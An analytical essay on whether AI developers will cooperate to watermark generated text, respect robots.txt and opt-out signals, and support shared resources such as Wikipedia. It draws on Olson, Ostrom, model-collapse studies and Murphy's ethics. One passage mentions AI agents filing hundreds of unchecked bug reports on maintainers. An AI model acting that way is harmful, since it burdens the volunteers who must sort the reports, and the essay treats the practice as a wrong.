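Mancur Olson described a case in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that needs no cooperation. Suppose one large developer gains 4 from marking its own text and spends 3 to do it. It comes out 1 ahead even if nobody joins it. The other four developers each get a benefit of 1 for free and still have no reason to mark, so the web gets marked text from only one company in five. Olson observed that in such groups smaller members tend to exploit larger ones.

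OpenAI's conduct fits the first description fairly well. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a working but unreleased text watermark, and that nearly 30 percent of the ChatGPT users the company surveyed said they would use the chatbot less if it marked text and a rival didn't. OpenAI introduced a watermark in the EU in October 2026, when the law there was about to require marks from its established competitors as well. Google looks more like Olson's large firm, because it watermarked Gemini's text before any law required it. Google also runs the largest search engine, so it may benefit more from knowing which pages its own model wrote, though watermarking may just have had few drawbacks for it.

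The survey also suggests that much of what a developer loses by marking goes to other developers, since a user who leaves one chatbot usually switches to another. If a single rule covers all five companies, those users' only alternative is to run models themselves, and the cost of 3 could shrink a good deal. A company can therefore sensibly refuse to mark alone and still welcome a law that makes everyone do it.

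Both versions of the game leave out everyone except the developers. Suppose each developer's marks are worth only 0.5 to each of the five, because the developers can already filter out much generated text by other means. If all five mark, each gets 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so they would unanimously agree not to. But suppose each developer's marks also save volunteers and readers work worth 2. Each set of marks is then worth 4.5 in total, more than the 3 a developer gives up to provide it. Getting the developers to cooperate wouldn't help here, because they would agree not to mark and leave volunteers and readers with the extra work.

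### Two models of contamination between developers

Developers have more reason to cooperate if one company's output damages another's models. Two papers from 2026 try to put numbers on this.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, borrows the mathematics of infectious disease. Models contaminate collections of text, which then contaminate the next models. Developers can clean a collection or retrain a model, but either can be contaminated again. As with a disease, contamination spreads if R₀, roughly the number of new cases that each case causes, is above 1. In the main scenario, models contaminate collections at a monthly rate of 0.216 and collections contaminate models at 0.340. Contaminated collections leave the pool through cleaning or old age at 0.119, and contaminated models leave at 0.090. This gives

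R₀ = √[(0.216 × 0.340) ÷ (0.119 × 0.090)] ≈ 2.6

R₀ is 1.1 in the optimistic scenario and 6.6 in the pessimistic one. To bring R₀ below 1 in the main scenario by cleaning alone, developers would have to raise the monthly cleaning rate from about 0.1 to 0.8.

These inputs are too weak to support a forecast. The first rate comes from six data points on how common generated text was. The cleaning rate is the share of generated text that detectors catch, about 85 percent, multiplied by the share of platforms that use them, about 12 percent. That gives a proportion, but the model uses it as a monthly rate. The model also counts a collection as infected only when it contains enough generated text to make models measurably worse, and nobody knows how much that is. Wang calls the calibration illustrative and says it doesn't measure the real R₀.

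Wang also ran experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In each round, Wang trained a fresh copy on a mixture of human text and the previous copy's output, then measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After seven rounds, perplexity was 33.5 with only human text, 35.9 with half generated text, and 126.9 with only generated text. Using five models instead of one to generate the text made a small difference when the mixture contained no human text, and no difference that Wang could detect when half of it was human.

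If larger models behave similarly, the share of generated text in a developer's training data matters much more than whose models wrote it. A developer can reduce that share by filtering, whatever its rivals do. The experiments therefore give companies a selfish reason to filter but little reason to act jointly. The disease model can't predict whether they would act, because the developers in it follow fixed rates instead of making decisions.

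*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) models developers who choose what data to buy from many producers. Human-made data becomes more valuable as the market fills with generated data. In a simulation with 1,024 producers and 16 developers, the best subsidy level for human-made data cut the generated share from 41 to 22 percent and lowered model quality by about 1 percent. Mandatory disclosure of where data came from cut the share to 28 percent and cost less to carry out.

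The subsidy formula divides a measure of how far generated data has drifted from human data by twice the harm that each unit of drift does. If that harm doubles, the recommended subsidy halves, which is odd because a subsidy meant to prevent harm would normally rise with it. The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports that its estimate of how fast quality falls, 0.181, matches a theoretical prediction of 0.183. But the prediction comes from fitting a curve to the model's own figures, so the match shows only that two fitted numbers are close. The paper also calls its calibration partial, and it assumes that provenance can be detected and that nobody fakes it.

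One of the paper's arguments is plausible even without the numbers. If only the sellers know where their data came from, a scheme that depends on their reports can't reliably reward human work unless someone else can check them. But neither model includes Wikipedia volunteers, who don't sell data or train AI.

### Ostrom's eight principles

Some groups do look after a shared resource for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users ran themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed over the winter. In some Spanish irrigation systems, the farmer waiting for the next turn watches the farmer using the water, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Ostrom found that the lasting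 arrangements tended to share eight features.

| Principle | What it requires | How far web text meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource | Poorly: anyone can crawl, and crawlers can give false names |
| Fitting rules | Rules suit local conditions | Poorly: archives, shops and encyclopedias all rely on the same short file |
| Participation | Most users can help change the rules | Partly: editors vote on Wikipedia's rules, but have little say in how developers use its text |
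| Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, watch for breaches | Partly: a site sees who requests a page, but not what happens to the text later |
| Sanctions | Penalties start small and grow | Partly: a site can slow a crawler and then block it |
| Dispute settlement | Quick and cheap | Poorly: disputes with developers go to court for years |
| Right to self-organise | Governments let users make rules | Mostly, though competition law limits what rivals may agree |
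| Nested layers | Small groups belong to larger ones | Partly: language editions have the Wikimedia Foundation above them, but no layer includes the developers |

Wikipedia's governance of its own editors meets most of these principles. Editors watch each other's changes, usually warn people before blocking them, and elect a committee to settle disputes that can't be settled otherwise. A developer can use everything the editors produce without taking part in this governance. Noroozian and colleagues cite Ostrom in calling for clear boundaries between wanted and unwanted uses of the commons, with suitable sanctions for crossing them.

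One objection to using Ostrom here is that she studied small groups with a shared future. Her cases had between 50 and 15,000 users, who depended heavily on the resource for their income. Most expected to live beside it all their lives, and expected their children to do the same. The web has billions of users, and an AI company may not exist in ten years.

The usual reply is that only a few companies train the leading models, so few need to cooperate. There are fewer of them than there are farmers sharing most irrigation canals, and the companies' engineers already meet in standards bodies. This is a good reply for watermarks, since marking the output of a few large chatbots would cover a lot of text. It is much weaker for crawling, which anyone with a server can do.

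Being few also doesn't give developers a shared future. A farmer in Törbel had no other pasture, while a developer can fall back on old archives and synthetic data. A company that believes the next two years will decide the market has a low d in the calculation above, however few rivals it has.

### How well crawlers obey robots.txt

Robots.txt, the file in which a site lists its requests to crawlers, is the oldest test of whether companies follow a shared rule that nobody enforces. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 36 websites at their university for 40 days. On one busy site, they put up three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. They tracked 130 bots that gave a recognisable name and many that didn't.

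Bots obeyed robots.txt files less as the rules in them got stricter. Those that analyse search rankings obeyed best, search engines' crawlers were among the worst, and AI crawlers came in between. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some of the apparent violations came from impostors using a well-behaved crawler's name, so the results don't prove that any particular company broke the rules. They also come from a single university's sites.

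Kim and colleagues also describe a smaller study with a more encouraging result. Of seven AI crawlers that visited a test site, six belonged to companies that had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six did. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file. Its owner, TikTok's parent company ByteDance, had made no such promise. Seven crawlers are a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a company that breaks a public promise risks its reputation, and others can detect the breach in their server logs.

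Many site owners are restricting AI crawlers rather than relying on promises. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, tracked the rules of sites used in major training datasets. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment, the study found that robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers went from covering almost none of the text in those datasets to more than 5 percent between April 2023 and April 2024. For the most actively maintained sites, the figure was over a quarter.

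One developer's crawling can lead websites to block other developers too. An owner whose server keeps failing may not know which crawler is responsible, and may block every AI company they have heard of. Longpre and colleagues found that sites restricted large, well-known companies such as OpenAI the most. Crawlers that give their real names are easier to block than anonymous ones, so these restrictions partly penalize developers for being honest. Longpre and colleagues also warned that the restrictions could make open training datasets worse. An open project that respects robots.txt loses access to the restricted pages even if it didn't cause the problem.

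### The shared opt-out of October 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been trying since early 2025 to give websites a better way to state their wishes. Its AI Preferences group planned to finish by August 2025. According to IETF slides, the draft failed its final review within the group, which moved the deadline to August 2026.

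The main difficulty was deciding which uses a website could allow or refuse. According to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of that November's meetings, search companies explained that they also train models to produce ordinary search results. A site that refused all training might therefore disappear from search. Other participants feared that a broad category called "automated processing" would let publishers refuse screen readers for blind people. By March 2026 the group had removed many of the disputed terms. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft from August, still warned that its contents did not reflect a consensus.

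On 30 October 2026, four of the largest developers, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced without waiting for the group that they would honour a shared signal against AI training. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but names a purpose, AI training, instead of a crawler. That one rule covers every participating company and can apply to all or part of the site. One Anthropic engineer, Kelley, wrote the proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which has no formal standing at the IETF.

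None of the four companies had begun to honour the opt-out signal when they announced it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI expects to do so "in the coming months", and Anthropic has begun the work but has not given a date. Microsoft will stop treating its older NoArchive and NoCache settings as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so owners who rely on those settings will have to act to keep their protection.

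The announcement shows that rivals can act together, at least when the step requires little of them. By announcing on the same day, the four developers avoided the risk of going first. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and encourages other developers to join. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not among the four. The announcement also had some legal background. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that most of the largest American and European developers had already signed an EU code of practice that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences.

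Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, points out that the signal has no setting for search. The two companies that run nearly the whole web search market could have made it simple for sites to allow search while refusing training, but they didn't. At Google, the signal will also keep a site's pages out of Gemini answers that cite the web, but there is no common rule for answers written from retrieved pages.

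The signal is also harder to police than a ban on crawling. A site's owner can see in the server logs that a crawler fetched a forbidden page. But if Google or Microsoft fetches a page for search, as the signal allows, the owner has no good way to tell whether the text later went into a training set. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* charter excludes both technical enforcement and audits of AI training from the group's work. This matches the case in the five-developer game where rivals take longer to notice cheating.

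An opt-out only lets owners withdraw their text, but Wikipedia's volunteers mostly want people to reuse theirs, on fair conditions. In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed "CC signals", which would let an owner allow AI use in return for credit, a contribution of money or help to the owner, a contribution to the wider commons, or the release of an open model. These conditions come much closer to a duty to give back than anything the four companies have promised. But they depend largely on developers' goodwill, and each would burden developers more than leaving a page out of a training set. Website owners may also be slow to adopt the signals. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research that found few sites had adopted newer signals such as NoAI.

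### Promises, laws, levies and pooled money

A voluntary code works best if each signer's promise depends on the others'. Suppose the five developers sign a pledge to mark their text that takes effect only if all five sign. A company that refuses forgoes the 2 it would have gained, because its refusal ends the deal. But this also means any one of them can veto it. If the pledge instead takes effect with four signers, each of them gains 4 − 3 = 1, and the company that stays out gains 4. The four are still better off than if nobody marked, so a partial agreement can be worth having, though they will resent the fifth.

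A law can remove the advantage of not marking. In the example, a penalty of more than 2 makes marking the better choice whatever the others do. If regulators catch only one offender in four, the penalty has to exceed 8, so the law depends on regulators being able to check compliance. It also applies only within its own territory, as the EU's and China's marking rules do.

Britain has imposed binding rules on Google, unlike the voluntary October signal. According to PPC Land, its competition authority had done so by June 2026, and Google had begun testing the new controls. The Decoder reports that Google must let publishers remove their content from its AI search features, credit sources with links, and get publishers' consent before fine-tuning models on their content. The rules cover AI search features, which the October signal left out. That's what one would expect, since Google has more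 to lose if publishers can refuse those features than if they can refuse training. But the rules bind only Google, and The Decoder doubts that the opt-outs will weaken the company.

A levy raises money without anyone having to prove a breach. Many European countries already charge a small levy on devices and blank discs to compensate authors for private copying, and collecting societies divide up the proceeds. A similar levy on AI companies would also apply to developers that won't act voluntarily. But collecting societies pay the rights holders who register with them, which would leave out most of Wikipedia's pseudonymous editors. A levy would also give developers no reason to mark their text or crawl considerately unless those that did paid a lower rate.

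A voluntary fund has the original problem, because a company that pays in 3 gets back only 1. A fund for server costs would be more stable if each company paid in proportion to its traffic. Suppose crawlers cost a host 10 million dollars a year. A company that causes 40 percent of the load would pay 4 million dollars, and a start-up that causes 1 percent would pay 100,000. If the start-up refused, the fund would be only 1 percent short.

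Server capacity is the only one of these shared resources that an owner can often stop others from using. The owner can deal with each company separately, as the Wikimedia Foundation does through Wikimedia Enterprise, so the companies don't have to agree with one another. Anonymous crawlers can avoid such deals, so a rule requiring crawlers to identify themselves would help. The case for a law is stronger for marking AI-generated text than for server costs, because nobody can stop a developer that doesn't mark its text from benefiting when others mark theirs.

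### What one developer owes while others hold back

Philosophers disagree about how much people must do when others don't do their part. Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people who share a duty to help others each have to give up only as much as they would if everyone complied. On this view, the company that causes 40 percent of the host's load owes only 4 million dollars, even if the others pay nothing.

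Critics reply with an example in which two children are drowning and one of the two adults nearby walks away. The other adult surely can't save one child and then leave because that was a fair share. That seems right, but it depends on how grave the harm is and how easily someone can prevent it. If unpaid bills were about to take Wikipedia offline, a very rich company might have to pay more than its share. It would have less reason to do so if the only harm were an hour of slow pages.

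Murphy's principle concerns helping, but several of a developer's duties are about not doing harm. A company whose crawler overloads a server can't excuse itself by pointing to other crawlers that do the same, and neither can a company whose agent files hundreds of unchecked bug reports by pointing to other agents. Each bad report the company prevents is one fewer for maintainers to deal with, whatever other agents do.

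AI developers have a duty to give credit even if their rivals don't. Under Hart's principle of fair play, they owe it to Wikipedia's editors, who have already done their part, so another chatbot's failure to link to a Wikipedia article doesn't remove the duty.

Marking is the hardest case because its value depends partly on what other developers do. If only one company marks its text, an editor learns very little from the absence of a mark. Each mark still helps, though, so the duty is weaker but remains. Even if marking drove 30 percent of a developer's users to a rival that doesn't mark, the other 70 percent would now produce marked text, where before there was none. The departures could make the web worse only if the rival were more careless in other ways, for example by letting its agents post in bulk.

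Acting when rivals do not could still hurt a company badly, and there is a limit to what it has to bear. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need not follow the rules of peace when nobody else does, because they would only make themselves prey. A small developer that would lose a third of its revenue can fairly appeal to this argument. The argument is less convincing from a company with over a billion weekly users, which could try the change on long answers or in one country first and measure how many people leave.

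A company can't do some things alone, such as build a tool that reads every developer's watermark, but it still owes a willingness to take part. It can publish the technical details that such a tool would need, say publicly how many rivals would have to join before it acts, and support a law that binds all developers. A company that lobbies against a rule requiring its competitors to mark their text too can't credibly blame competition for its own failure to do so.
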